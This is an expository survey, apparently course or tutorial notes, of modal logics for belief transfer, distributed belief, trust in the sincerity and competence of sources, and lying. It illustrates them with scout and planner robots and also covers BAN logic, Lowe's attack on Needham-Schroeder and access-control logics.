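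Even with the repair, two sources cannot disagree about facts. The four-line derivation does not require φ to be about belief, so it works unchanged for p. This was probably the worst consequence of unrestricted transfer for someone combining reports from several sensors.

The source still cannot believe "p, and i does not believe p" when p is a fact. Because the factual rule is an axiom, necessitation applies to it and we again get B_j(B_j p → B_i p), so the source again believes that the receiver agrees. To avoid this, a modeller would have to treat the rule as true at the actual world, not as an axiom. The scout could then believe that the planner had missed the news, but that belief would be false.

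If there are only two agents and the factual rule holds in both directions, restricting the rule to factual formulas has no effect. B_i φ and B_j φ are then equivalent for factual φ, so we can replace one agent's operator with the other's, starting with the innermost. In KD45, nested operators of a single agent reduce to unnested ones, so we can repeat this replacement outwards and show that the two agents agree on every formula, including those about belief. They can disagree only if there is a third agent about whom they hold different beliefs.

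The restricted rule is also awkward because it is no longer a full schema. The S5 system in Cheng's slides includes a substitution rule that replaces p with any formula. We have to give up that rule, because applying it to B_j p → B_i p brings back the full axiom.

The restricted rule also has no frame condition of its own. The proof that inclusion requires R_i ⊆ R_j used only the instance with a plain letter p, so any frame that validates the factual rule also validates the full axiom. The two differ only in models, which also fix which letters are true at each world. If there are finitely many letters, the factual rule holds at w when, for each world that i considers possible there, j considers possible some world that agrees with it on every letter, even if the agents' beliefs differ between those two worlds.

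### Pooling everything at once

If R_i is included in both R_j and R_k, it is included in the arrows that j and k share. The receiver i therefore believes whatever follows from the two sources' beliefs taken together, which can include conclusions that neither source believes alone.

Logicians study this combination independently of any receiver. For a group G, let w R_G v hold when w R_a v holds for every agent a in G. Then

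D_G φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that w R_G v.

When the individual relations represent knowledge, D_G φ means that φ is distributed knowledge in the group. When they represent belief, φ is distributed belief. (The operator D_G is unrelated to axiom D.)

At w3 in the bridge model, the scout and the planner each have consistent beliefs but share no arrows, so D_G φ is true there for every φ. This cannot happen with knowledge, because axiom T requires every agent to have an arrow from the actual world to itself, which the whole group then shares.

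Intersecting relations preserves the transitive and Euclidean conditions but not the serial one, so *Group Belief* concludes that, if belief means KD45, distributed belief is not really a kind of belief. The problem does not show up under inclusion, because inclusion assumes that the sources' pooled beliefs are consistent. The receiver must have at least one arrow from every world, and all its sources must share that arrow.

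*Variations on distributed belief* (Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes, 2024) keeps the intersection but applies it only to subgroups whose pooled beliefs are consistent and would become inconsistent if any other member were added. A group has cautious distributed belief in φ if every such subgroup has distributed belief in φ, and bold distributed belief if at least one does.

For example, suppose one robot believes that the bridge is open, a second believes that it is closed, and a third, which has a map, believes that trucks can reach the depot if the bridge is open. The third robot can join either of the others, so there are two subgroups. The group cautiously believes only what both subgroups support, such as the third robot's belief that trucks can reach the depot if the bridge is open. It boldly believes that the bridge is open, that it is closed, and that trucks can reach the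 depot. It never boldly believes the contradiction "open and closed", because no consistent subgroup believes it. Two bold beliefs therefore cannot always be joined with "and". Cautious beliefs can, but a single dissenter can block a cautious belief, since a subgroup counts however few members it has.

*Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) pools the agents' observations instead of their beliefs. The group's beliefs are those of an imaginary agent that sees everything any member sees and forms beliefs by the same rule as an individual. They therefore satisfy all of KD45, including consistency. If the scout sees the barrier at the bridge, the imaginary agent sees it too, and the planner's outdated opinion never enters the pool as a separate item.

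*Graded Distributed Belief* (Lorini, 2025) starts from belief bases, the stores of information from which the agents' arrows are computed. After merging the members' bases, Lorini measures how firmly the group believes φ by how much information one could remove before the group could no longer deduce φ. A conclusion that the group can deduce in several ways is therefore firmer than one that rests on a single entry. But if those deductions all depend on the same report, the group's belief may look firmer than its evidence warrants.

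### Gaining access to another agent's database

Inclusion and distributed knowledge describe how agents' information is related at a given time. *Learning What Others Know* (Baltag and Smets, 2020) adds events that change these relations. In the paper, agents keep information in databases, and one agent can gain access to another's database with permission or by hacking. The logic models knowledge that obeys S5.

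It contains a new kind of formula, i ≼ j, which means that i knows at least as much as j. This is true at w when every world i considers possible at w is also one that j considers possible at w. It is the frame condition for inclusion applied to a single world, so i ≼ j can be true at one world and false at another. The transfer principle becomes conditional:

i ≼ j → (K_j φ → K_i φ).

Baltag and Smets call this axiom Knowledge Transfer and state it for groups as well as individuals. A further axiom, i ≼ j → K_i(i ≼ j), means that if agent i knows at least as much as agent j, then i knows that it does.

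An event specifies whose databases each agent reads, always including its own. After the event, an agent keeps only the arrows shared by everyone whose database it has read. If the planner reads the scout's database, the planner's new relation is R_i ∩ R_j, and distributed knowledge between the two becomes the planner's own knowledge.

In one of Baltag and Smets's examples, four possible states form a square. One agent can tell left from right, a second can tell top from bottom, and a third can tell the two diagonals apart. None of them knows the actual state. When the second agent shares its database with everyone, the other two can work out which state is actual. The second agent learns nothing and is the only one still uncertain.

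Treating transfer as an event solves the problem with Moore sentences. Before the planner reads the database, the scout can know that the bridge is open and that the planner does not know it. Afterwards the planner knows that the bridge is open, and the scout's earlier thought is no longer true. The planner has ruled out some worlds without having to adopt a sentence that it could never know. Its advantage is limited to the database as it was when the planner read it. If the scout reads a third robot's database at the same moment, it may learn things that the planner does not know.

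Permission makes no difference in this logic if everyone knows about the access. A hacker who publicly boasts of a break-in produces the same pattern of knowledge as an owner who openly grants access. To model secret access, Baltag and Smets give the agents arrows between possible events as well as between possible worlds. If a victim cannot tell a break-in from an uneventful day, arrows connect the two. Because these arrows satisfy the S5 conditions, the victim must always consider the break-in possible. S5 does not allow false beliefs, so it cannot represent the more dangerous case, in which the victim is wrongly confident that nobody has read its files.

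The logic also cannot represent a database that contains errors. If we applied the same update to the beliefs in the bridge model, the planner would adopt the scout's mistake at w2. At w3 the planner would have no arrows left, so it would believe everything.

### What is pooled, and what may be

Baltag and Smets model access to a whole database partly because an agent's information may not fit into a message. Suppose one agent shares a numerical password with another while a third watches. The onlooker knows they have shared a number but has to allow for infinitely many possible messages.

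Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, ask what agents would have to do to turn their separate knowledge into shared knowledge. The agents might exchange sentences, or combine their information without using sentences, for example by merging databases. If they exchange sentences, each agent might contribute one or infinitely many, all at once or in turn. Success might require every agent to learn φ, or only one. These choices give 12 definitions of distributed knowledge, some of which are equivalent. For instance, if each agent contributes a single sentence, the order makes no difference, and if one agent can learn φ, then all of them can.

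Agents can sometimes learn less by exchanging sentences than by pooling their information directly. Suppose one agent has ruled out world s1 and another has ruled out s2, but no formula of the language is true in one of these worlds and false in the other. Intersecting their arrows eliminates both worlds, but the agents can't eliminate either by talking, because neither can express what it has ruled out. Whatever a group can learn by exchanging sentences is also distributed knowledge in the intersection sense, but the converse can fail.

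All 12 definitions describe the situation before the agents pool their information. If agent b knows p and agent a knows that it does not know p, then the Moore sentence p ∧ ¬K_a p is distributed knowledge between them, although a can never know it. If they pooled their information, they would learn that the sentence had been true, but it would now be false because a would know p.

Dong (2024), in *Permissible Knowledge Pooling*, deals with the same difficulty by limiting a transfer law to factual formulas. If *a* knows a fact, then *b* knows it after *a* shares its knowledge with *b*. The restriction does less harm here than it did with inclusion because the law describes the result of sharing, so *a* can know something beforehand that *b* doesn't.

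Dong also argues that intersection pools too much, and that agents should share only what they know. In the main example, one server knows how users are linked to user IDs (p → q) and another knows how IDs are linked to the websites visited (q → r). Dong says a customer with access to both learns p → r but not p, whereas intersecting the arrows would also yield p.

Dong's five-state model does not support this contrast. In that model the first server also knows q and the second also knows q → p, so a customer who receives everything the servers know can deduce p. More generally, in a finite model where formulas can distinguish all the worlds, each agent knows a sentence that describes exactly the worlds it considers possible, so sharing all its knowledge has the same effect as intersecting arrows. To keep p from the customer, the servers would have to share only selected sentences, such as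 the two conditionals.

The example is more convincing as an argument about permission. The company may sell access to either server, but Dong says the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, forbids selling both to the same customer, because together they reveal which websites each user visited. A rule that checks each transfer separately would approve both sales. To catch the breach, it would have to account for what the customer already knows and what would follow from adding the new information. Dong therefore distinguishes permission to share information from permission to know it.

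## From a statement to a belief: sincerity, competence and authority

Most of the rules so far start from what the source believes, but a planner at the other end of a radio link cannot observe that. It receives the scout's statement, "the bridge is open", and has to infer first that the scout believes it and then that the bridge is in fact open.

Robert Demolombe gave each part of this inference a name and a formula. Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, collect his definitions. Let Inf_ji φ mean "j has informed i that φ". Three assumptions take the receiver i from the statement to the belief:

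1. Inf_ji φ → B_i Inf_ji φ. The receiver notices what the source tells it.
2. B_i(Inf_ji φ → B_j φ). The receiver trusts the source's sincerity about φ.
3. B_i(B_j φ → φ). The receiver trusts the source's competence about φ.

Suppose j informs i that φ. If i notices, then B_i Inf_ji φ. By axiom K, B_i B_j φ follows from this and i's trust in j's sincerity, and B_i φ then follows from i's trust in j's competence. The derivation does not use the introspection axioms, 4 and 5, which Amgoud and Demolombe leave out of their logic of belief.

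Assumptions 2 and 3 concern one φ at a time. A patient can trust a doctor's competence about one diagnosis but not another. The receiver therefore does not have to believe that the source is infallible, whereas the trust axiom requires this belief.

Sincerity and competence are two of six properties, each of which is an implication between two of these statements: j informs i of φ, j believes φ, and φ is true. Each pair of statements gives two implications, one in each direction. Agent i trusts j in a property when i believes the corresponding implication.

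| Property of the source | What i believes when it trusts j in this property |
|---|---|
| Sincerity | Inf_ji φ → B_j φ |
| Cooperativity | B_j φ → Inf_ji φ |
| Competence | B_j φ → φ |
| Vigilance | φ → B_j φ |
| Validity | Inf_ji φ → φ |
| Completeness | φ → Inf_ji φ |

Trust in sincerity and competence implies trust in validity, but not the other way round. For example, suppose a doctor reads out a diagnosis made by an assistant. A patient who trusts the assistant but not the doctor believes the diagnosis without believing that the doctor does. Likewise, when a robot relays messages it cannot assess, a recipient can believe them without believing that the robot does.

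The access axiom, B_j φ → B_i B_j φ, follows if the source tells the receiver everything it believes (cooperativity) and the receiver notices every statement and always trusts the source's sincerity. A modeller who adopts the axiom for two machines that communicate only by messages is therefore assuming all three conditions.

### What is left when a step fails

If the radio drops the scout's message, the planner may simply learn nothing. But if it trusts the scout's completeness, it may also draw a false conclusion from the silence. Amgoud and Demolombe give the example of a guard who warns the people in a building when the lift fails. Residents who hear no warning conclude that the lift works, and they are wrong if the warning was lost. The logic excludes this case by assuming that i notices both when j informs it of something and when j does not.

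If the planner hears the message but doubts the scout's sincerity, it believes only that the scout told it φ (B_i Inf_ji φ). It cannot infer that the scout believes φ, so trusting the scout's competence does not help. Similarly, a patient may think a doctor is excellent at diagnosing cancer and still disbelieve "you don't have cancer" because the patient suspects the doctor wants to spare them bad news.

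If the planner trusts the scout's sincerity but not its competence, it comes to believe only that the scout believes φ (B_i B_j φ). The planner in the bridge model already believes this, so it would learn nothing new from a sincere report by the scout.

When all three assumptions hold, the planner ends up with B_i p and B_i B_j p whatever the facts are. Suppose the scout says that the bridge is open:

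| The scout | What it believes | The bridge | The planner's belief about the bridge | The planner's belief about the scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and right | open | open | true | true |
| Sincere but mistaken | open | closed | false | true |
| Lying, and wrong about the bridge | closed | open | true | false |
| Lying, and right about the bridge | closed | closed | false | false |
| Talking without an opinion | neither | either | true or false | false |

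The planner cannot tell which of these rows it is in. In the third, the scout saw a barrier on a side road, thought it was on the bridge, and said "open" to mislead the planner. The two faults cancel, so the planner's route is fine, but the planner now wrongly expects the scout to use the bridge too. If the planner later checks the report against the facts, it will find the report correct and may trust the scout more.

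The lucky liar also shows an odd consequence of defining competence one proposition at a time. The scout is in fact competent about p when B_j p → p holds. This holds trivially for the liar because it does not believe p, even though it falsely believes ¬p. A planner that wants to rely on the scout's opinion, whether the scout believes p or ¬p, must trust its competence about both.

### Trusting that the speaker means it

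Sometimes a receiver has good reason to stop at B_i B_j φ. A police officer may hear two witnesses contradict each other and think both of them honest. Leturc and Bonnet (2018), in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, built a logic for receivers like this one. They write trust in sincerity as an operator of its own, here T_ij φ, "i trusts in the sincerity of j about φ". Its central axiom is

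T_ij φ → B_i B_j φ.

No axiom lets us derive B_i φ from this, so the officer can trust one witness about p and another about ¬p without contradiction. The officer can also believe p while trusting the sincerity of the witness who denies it.

When a single witness says both φ and ¬φ, Leturc and Bonnet use an extra axiom, T_ij φ → ¬T_ij ¬φ, to rule out trusting the witness about both. This axiom is redundant. If i trusted j about both φ and ¬φ, the central axiom would give B_i B_j φ and B_i B_j ¬φ, so i would believe that j's beliefs are inconsistent, which KD45 already excludes.

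The operator applies once i has heard from j, so Leturc and Bonnet use no separate symbol for informing. But T_ij obeys axiom K and necessitation, so i trusts j's sincerity about every theorem and about every consequence of what it already trusts j about, including consequences j has never mentioned. T_ij φ is therefore less informative about a particular statement than its reading suggests.

Leturc and Bonnet also quote an earlier version of Demolombe's definition, which uses the knowledge operator K_i where the later version uses the belief operator B_i. Since whatever an agent knows is true, a receiver with trust of this earlier kind could never be lied to about φ.

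Trust in sincerity is not transitive. If i trusts j's sincerity when j reports that it trusts k's sincerity about φ, i need not trust k, because j can be sincere but wrong about k. It follows only that i believes that j believes that k believes φ (B_i B_j B_k φ). To believe φ itself, i would also have to trust j's competence about what k believes and then k's competence about φ.

### Lies, bullshit and things left unsaid

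*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) defines several forms of insincerity in a logic with operators for belief, communication and intention. Below, I_j φ means "j intends φ". The paper's communication operator obeys stronger axioms than Inf_ji (for instance, whoever communicates p ∧ q also communicates p), but it has the same role in the definitions, so the table uses Inf_ji.

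| Act | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere communication | Inf_ji φ ∧ B_j φ | |
| Lie | Inf_ji φ ∧ B_j ¬φ ∧ I_j B_i φ | A salesperson who thinks a product poor tells a customer that it is good |
| Bullshit | Inf_ji φ ∧ ¬B_j φ ∧ ¬B_j ¬φ | A consultant paid by the hour recommends shares without any view on whether they are a good buy |
| Withholding | ¬Inf_ji φ ∧ B_j φ ∧ I_j ¬B_i φ | A job applicant keeps quiet about a criminal record |
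| Half-truth | Sincere communication of φ, meant to make i believe φ and conclude a further claim δ that j thinks false and does not correct | John tells Mary that he has a permanent job, and leaves out that the company is nearly bankrupt |

The definition of a lie requires only that the speaker believes the statement false, so the lucky liar, whose statement happens to be true, is still lying. The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who saw indifference to the truth as its essence. The consultant has no stake in what the client believes about shares. A salesperson who knows nothing about a product but praises it for the commission does have a stake in what the customer believes, and Sakama and colleagues call this intentional bullshit. If a speaker communicates something and intends the hearer to believe it, the act must be a sincere communication, a lie or intentional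 bullshit.

Some lies are meant only to change what the hearer thinks the speaker believes. Suppose a crime boss has found out that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and tells that man that the organisation has no informants. The boss can't expect the agent to believe this, but he wants the agent to think that the boss does. Sakama and colleagues define this as a separate kind of lie, with I_j B_i B_j φ in place of I_j B_i φ. In terms of the derivation, the boss needs the agent to trust his sincerity but not his competence.

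One lie among sincere statements makes their conjunction a lie, but the conjunction of two pieces of bullshit isn't always bullshit. A speaker with no opinion on either claim may be sure that they can't both be true, and in asserting both together would be saying something they believe false.

John's half-truth meets every condition in the derivation, since he is both sincere and right about the job. Mary correctly comes to believe that he has a permanent position, and because she believes that permanent positions bring a stable income, she wrongly infers that he has one. Trust in John's sincerity and competence about the job could not have protected her from this conclusion, because he never stated it. She also relied on John to mention the bankruptcy if he expected it. This is trust in cooperativity, B_i(B_j φ → Inf_ji φ), which a speaker exploits by withholding information.

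Sakama and colleagues rank the four forms of dishonesty. Under their maxims, an agent should never lie if bullshit will achieve its aim, should prefer withholding information to both, and should prefer a half-truth to all three. They suggest that an agent caught telling a half-truth might still deserve to be trusted not to lie, whereas one caught lying deserves no trust. The ranking reflects how much untruth the speaker utters, but it is a much less convincing guide to how much harm the hearer suffers, because an agent that follows the maxims will choose the form of deception that a hearer who relies on the speaker's sincerity and competence is least able to detect.

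### Announcements that may be false

The definitions of dishonesty describe the speaker and leave open whether anyone is deceived. Dynamic epistemic logic covers the hearer, using operations that turn a model of what agents believed before an event into a model of what they believe afterwards.

The simplest event is a public announcement. The standard update for announcing φ deletes all the worlds where φ is false and the arrows to and from them. Everyone then considers only φ-worlds possible and is aware that the others do too.

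This update presupposes that φ is true. If φ is false at the actual world, the update deletes that world, and the agents' beliefs can no longer be evaluated there. By convention, "after the announcement of φ, ψ holds" counts as true at any world where φ is false, because nobody can make the announcement there. At w2, where a flood has closed the bridge, "after the announcement that the bridge is open, the planner believes it" is therefore trivially true.

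With knowledge, the presupposition that the announcement is true ensures that the actual world survives the update and every agent still has an arrow to it. With false beliefs, even a true announcement can make an agent's beliefs inconsistent. Suppose someone correctly announces at w2 that the bridge is closed. The update deletes w1, the only world the scout considered possible, so the scout has no arrows left and believes every statement.

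Some theories assume still more about the speaker. In Davis's *Knowledge and Communication* (2005), an agent can inform another only of what it knows to be true, and this condition is universally known, so the hearer can draw rich conclusions. Suppose Alice tells Bob that no one has ever told her she has a sister, and she knows that someone would have told her if she had one. It follows that Alice knows she has no sister. But nobody in such a theory can lie or pass on an honest mistake. Sakama and colleagues quote a critic who makes a similar complaint about Arcol, a language for communication between software agents. Arcol requires agents to be sincere and lets them assume that others are, which the critic says makes it unusable for electronic commerce or any kind of negotiation.

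To allow for false announcements, we can keep all the worlds and remove each hearer's arrows to those where φ was false. Suppose the actual world is w2, where the bridge is closed, and a control room broadcasts "the bridge is open". The planner loses its arrow to w2 and wrongly believes that the bridge is open. The control room does not appear in the model. *On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, makes the same simplification. It treats the liar as an outside observer, whose deceit succeeds if the addressee believes the lie afterwards.

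Cutting arrows suits a hearer who accepts anything. *Dynamics of lying* distinguishes three kinds of addressee. The credulous one believes everything it is told, even if its beliefs become inconsistent. The sceptical one believes what it is told only if that is consistent with its current beliefs. The belief-revising one also believes everything it is told, but changes its earlier beliefs to stay consistent. In the bridge model they fare as follows:

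| Addressee | Planner at w2 hears "open" (false) | Scout at w3 hears "open" (false) | Scout at w2 hears "closed" (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | believes "open" | believes everything | believes everything |
| Sceptical | believes "open" | keeps believing "closed" | keeps believing "open" |
| Belief-revising | believes "open" | switches to "open" | switches to "closed" |

The sceptical scout at w3 has seen the barrier and rightly ignores the false broadcast. At w2 the same policy makes it ignore a true correction. Scepticism protects the hearer's existing beliefs, whether true or false, so it does not protect the planner, which has no prior opinion. The revising scout accepts the true correction at w2, but it also accepts the false broadcast at w3. Modelling it takes more information, since the arrows do not show which world the scout should believe in after it gives up its current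 one. The usual remedy is to rank worlds by plausibility. None of the three policies takes the speaker's record into account.

A lie can also become true once it is believed. Suppose the control room announces at w2 that "the bridge is open or the planner believes that it is". Both halves are false at that point. A credulous planner then keeps only its arrow to w1 and so believes that the bridge is open, which makes the second half of the announcement true. *True Lies* (2016) is named after announcements of this kind.

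When the speaker is one of the agents in the model, its beliefs determine the type of announcement it makes. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) calls an announcement that p truthful if the speaker believes p, a lie if the speaker believes ¬p, and a bluff if the speaker believes neither. Bluffing is close to what Sakama and colleagues call bullshit. A truthful announcement can be false, as when the scout at w2 reports that the bridge is open. A credulous addressee takes a lie for a truthful announcement. A sceptical addressee who already believed the opposite has to work out whether the speaker is mistaken, bluffing or lying, or, in Demolombe's terms, whether competence or sincerity has failed.

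### Authority in place of competence

Machines on a network rarely have any way of judging each other's competence. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham published a logic for checking authentication protocols, the exchanges by which machines establish who they are talking to. This logic, known as BAN after its authors, gives some participants jurisdiction over certain statements. Its jurisdiction rule, with i as the receiver, is:

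from B_i(j controls φ) and B_i B_j φ, infer B_i φ.

Suppose machine i needs an encryption key to communicate privately with machine k. It sends key server j a request that includes a random number it has never used before. The server replies with a signed message that only i can read. The message contains this number and the statement φ: "K is a good key for i and k".

1. The signature checks out against the server's public key, so i believes that j said φ.
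2. The reply contains the new number, so j must have said φ recently. BAN then allows i to conclude that j believes φ.
3. i believes that j has jurisdiction over which keys are good, so i believes φ.

The first step corresponds to noticing the statement, with proof of who made it. The second builds sincerity into the rules of the logic, so i cannot choose whether to assume it. The third resembles trust in competence, since "j controls φ" lets i infer φ from j's belief in φ, but the reason for accepting it is different. A scout is competent about a bridge because it has been there, whereas the key server has jurisdiction because someone designed the system that way, which i accepts before any message arrives.

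Authority of this kind works best for statements that the source can make true. A county road office can close a bridge to traffic by declaring it closed, but it cannot make the bridge strong enough for a forty-tonne lorry by declaring that it is. The office needs competent engineers to judge how much the bridge can carry. A system that files both statements under "road office controls bridges" accepts the claim about strength on the office's authority, without evidence that the office is competent to judge it.

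### What Lowe found in 1995

The move from "said recently" to "believes" is safe only if participants say what they believe. BAN also relies on them to keep secrets. *A Logic of Sattestation* (Jaggard, Syverson and Meadows, 2024) describes BAN as a logic for honest "principals", the usual word for participants in a protocol.

The best-known case against this assumption concerns a protocol that Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. Two parties, Alice and Bob, each invent a random number and exchange the numbers in messages encrypted with each other's public keys. Because only Bob can read what Alice encrypts for him, and only Alice can read what he encrypts for her, each takes the return of their own number as proof that the other is present. The 1989 analysis in BAN logic found no attack on this exchange. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found one, which needs a third user, Mallory, with a perfectly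 valid key:

1. Alice starts an ordinary session with Mallory and sends him her number, encrypted for him.
2. Mallory decrypts it, encrypts it again for Bob, and sends it to Bob in Alice's name.
3. Bob replies with Alice's number and his own, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read this reply, so he passes it on to her.
4. Alice finds her own number in it and takes it for Mallory's reply. She sends Bob's number back, encrypted for Mallory.
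5. Mallory decrypts Bob's number and returns it to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice.

The attack works because one legitimate participant, Mallory, reveals the secrets it receives and impersonates another. Mallory breaks no encryption, and Alice follows the rules. Lowe fixed the protocol by having Bob include his name in his reply, so that Alice would see that it had not come from Mallory.

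Critics could fairly say that BAN's assumptions excluded the attacker that mattered, a dishonest user, but Burrows, Abadi and Needham had stated openly that they were not trying to deal with untrustworthy principals or the release of secrets. The proof was correct for a network of honest users, but it was dangerous to read it as a guarantee for a network that anyone could join.

### "Says" and "speaks for"

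In access control, a file server can grant or refuse Alice's request without determining what she believes. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues developed a logic for this in the early 1990s, using statements of the form "j says φ", which implies neither that j believes φ nor that φ is true. In this logic, "j controls φ" means (j says φ) → φ.

A second operator connects principals. "j speaks for k" means that

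(j says φ) → (k says φ), for every φ.

Suppose Alice controls the statement "Alice may read the file", and her signing key speaks for her. When the server receives the statement signed with that key, it concludes that Alice says the statement, because the key speaks for her, and that the statement is true, because she controls it. It then opens the file. If a thief has copied the key and signs the same statement, the server reaches the same conclusion and opens the file.

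"Speaks for" is the inclusion axiom with "says" in place of "believes", and it covers every statement just as inclusion covers every belief. But it does less damage, because it only implies that k has said something. Suppose two keys that both speak for Alice sign contradictory statements. Alice has then said a contradiction, and in the usual versions of the logic, where "says" is closed under logical consequence, she has said everything. The server will grant any request that Alice controls, but it will not grant requests outside her control or accept that the bridge is both open and closed. A receiver that adopted the contradictory statements as beliefs would lack this protection.

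Delegation is harder to limit. The logic usually includes a handoff rule, under which j speaks for k if k says that j does. Suppose j then says that m speaks for k. Because j speaks for k, k says so too, and by the handoff rule m speaks for k. A delegate can therefore appoint further delegates whom k has never heard of.

### Attestations on the web

Burrows, Abadi and Needham recognised that delegated jurisdiction can be complicated and did not try to reason about it. Jaggard and colleagues reason about it for a system in which websites vouch for each other. Each site's address combines an ordinary domain name with a string that encodes a public key. An attacker could pair their own key with a newspaper's domain name, so a visitor needs a reason to think that the two belong together. A press-freedom organisation can vouch for the pairing and attach a label such as "news".

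The logic has two operators, "says" and "trusts". Every statement counts as a public announcement, so if a site says something, every principal is aware that it did. This is Demolombe's noticing assumption extended to all receivers at once. Being aware of a statement does not commit anyone to its content. For that, a principal P needs three things, which the central axiom lists:

- P trusts site 1 as an authority for a label.
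- Site 1 says that site 2 has this label or a narrower one.
- Site 2 claims the same label as site 1 gave it, or a narrower one, for itself.

P then trusts that site 2 has the label given by site 1. P needs both statements because a site can't award itself a label, and an authority can't label a site that doesn't claim the label.

Labels are nested, which keeps authority local. Someone with authority over US government labels also has authority over the narrower Department of Justice label. In the paper's example, a directory run by a company's engineering division has authority to label research sites within that division. It tries to give such a label to a marketing server, which claims only to belong to the company. The axiom does not apply because the server's claim is broader than the label, so P learns nothing about the server from the exchange.

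The logic also separates the power to vouch from the power to appoint others who vouch, which an unrestricted "speaks for" combines. A principal may trust a site's labels without trusting its choice of further authorities. Jaggard and colleagues prove that anything a principal comes to trust either was one of its starting assumptions or follows from them through a chain of delegations, so the source of its trust can always be traced.

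The logic still assumes that sites are sincere, attesting only to what they believe. It also assumes that trust is never misplaced. In its models, whatever a principal trusts is true, and a site counts as an authority only if everything it attests with the labelled site's agreement is correct. If an authority makes a mistake of this kind, the models describe a principal that never trusted it, rather than one with a false belief. Such mistakes are realistic, because requiring the labelled site's agreement protects only against labels nobody asked for. An impostor that has fooled a press-freedom organisation into calling it a newspaper will also claim to be one.

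## Trust as a condition on taking over a belief

Churn-Jung Liau's logic BIT (2003), named after belief, information acquisition and trust, allows misplaced trust, unlike Jaggard and colleagues' logic. Like Demolombe's definitions, it lets an agent trust a source on one proposition but not on another, so the planner can accept what the scout says about the bridge and ignore the rest.

BIT combines KD45 belief and the operator Inf_ji with a third operator, for trust. T_ij φ means that i trusts j's judgement on the truth of φ, which is broader than the trust in sincerity for which Leturc and Bonnet later used the same symbol. The central axiom is

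(B_i Inf_ji φ ∧ T_ij φ) → B_i φ.

If i believes that j told it φ, and i trusts j on φ, then i believes φ. A second axiom, T_ij φ → B_i T_ij φ, makes i aware of its own trust.

Neither axiom mentions what j believes. *Inferring Trust* (Dastani, Herzig and colleagues, 2005) points out that i can therefore trust j without believing that j is sincere or competent. Liau includes both beliefs as an option, called "cautious trust".

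In BIT, a receiver can trust a source on every formula without thinking it infallible. The earlier derivation of infallibility began with the source's confidence in its own beliefs, which depends on axiom 5. Inf_ji does not obey that axiom, only K, D and necessitation. A source that tells i something therefore also tells i everything that follows from it, and never tells i both φ and ¬φ. Since BIT describes a single moment, it cannot represent a scout that reports "open" at noon and "closed" at two.

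### Trusting the scout on one thing only

A BIT model represents belief and information with arrows between worlds, but it represents trust with neighbourhood semantics. For each world and each pair of agents, the model lists some sets of worlds. T_ij φ is true at w if the set of all worlds where φ holds is on the list for i and j at w. The list may contain one set and leave out a larger or smaller one, so trust on φ carries over only to formulas logically equivalent to φ.

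Let p still mean that the bridge is open, and let q mean that it can carry a forty-tonne lorry. The scout has a camera but cannot measure loads, so the planner trusts it on p but not on q. There are four worlds, one for each combination of truth values for p and q, and the planner's list contains only the set of the two worlds where p is true. The scout reports p ∧ q.

| Formula | Has the scout reported it? | Does the planner trust the scout on it? | Does the planner believe it? |
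|---|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q | yes | no | no |
| p | yes, as part of p ∧ q | yes | yes |
| q | yes, as part of p ∧ q | no | no |
| p ∨ q | yes, since it follows from p ∧ q | no | yes, because it follows from p |

The planner sends cars over the bridge and keeps the lorries back. If a flood has closed the bridge, the planner's belief in p is false. The axiom keeps out some of the scout's errors, but the planner still takes over every error about p.

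If trust extended to consequences, the planner's trust in the scout on p would also cover p ∨ q, because p implies p ∨ q. If the scout then reported only q, it would also be reporting p ∨ q, and the planner would have to believe p ∨ q. If a water gauge had already convinced the planner that the bridge is closed, and so that p is false, the planner would conclude that q is true, based on a report from a source it does not trust about q.

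Trusting an agent on a conjunction does not imply trusting it on each part either. The planner might believe the scout if it said "the bridge is open and the new barrier is red", because only a scout that had been there would mention the colour. But the planner might still give no weight to the scout's report if it said only "the bridge is open".

Lorini, Jiang and Perrussel give a further reason for the weak semantics in *Trust-based belief change* (2014). Bill may trust his stockbroker Mary on whether a share will rise before he knows her answer. He then trusts her judgement that it will rise and equally her judgement that it will not. If trusting her on two claims implied trusting her on their conjunction, as it does for belief, he would trust her on a contradiction.

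The list comes from outside the logic. BIT rules out some combinations, since no agent can believe that j told it φ, trust j on φ and yet not believe φ. If the scout reports "open" while the gauge reads "closed", the planner has to give up either its trust in the scout on p or its belief in the gauge, and the axiom does not determine which. One of Liau's optional axioms extends trust from φ to ¬φ, and another lets trust in one agent lead to trust in a second agent on the same proposition, but both need some trust to start from.

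### Trusting a source you think is lying

Since BIT does not connect trust with the source's beliefs, i can trust j on p while believing that j believes not-p. Pearce and Uridia prove this with a small model in *Trust, Belief and Honesty* (2015) and find it counter-intuitive. In the bridge example, the planner can trust the scout on "open" while believing that the bridge is closed, that the scout knows this and that the scout has said so.

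That case seems harmless, since the scout just hasn't reported yet. The lucky liar described earlier is a worse case. The planner may be sure that the bridge is open, and also that the scout says it is open while believing it is closed. Under BIT, the planner can still trust the scout on p.

Pearce and Uridia rule out such cases with either of two axioms:

- T_ij p → B_i ¬B_j ¬p. If i trusts j on p, then i believes that j does not disbelieve p.
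- T_ij p → B_i B_j p. If i trusts j on p, then i believes that j believes p.

Leturc and Bonnet later built their logic of sincerity on the stronger axiom. As in their logic, this kind of trust does not imply that i believes p.

Pearce and Uridia also drop the information operator, which changes what trust can mean. If Bill trusts Mary on both "rise" and "not rise" before he has asked her, the weaker axiom would require him to believe that she has no opinion. The stronger one would require him to believe that she holds both opinions, which KD45 excludes. These axioms therefore suit trust in a statement the source has already made, but are a poor fit for trust in a source who has yet to answer.

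Pearce and Uridia's belief operator follows a logic called KS, which they prefer because they doubt negative introspection. One of its axioms is φ → B_i ¬B_i ¬φ. Let p mean that the bridge is open, and suppose the scout believes p when the bridge is closed. With ¬p for φ, the axiom implies that the scout also believes that it does not believe p. In KS, every agent with a false belief believes that it does not hold that belief. Pearce and Uridia say they could have proved similar completeness results with KD45, which describes a confidently mistaken scout much better.

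### Test questions and topics

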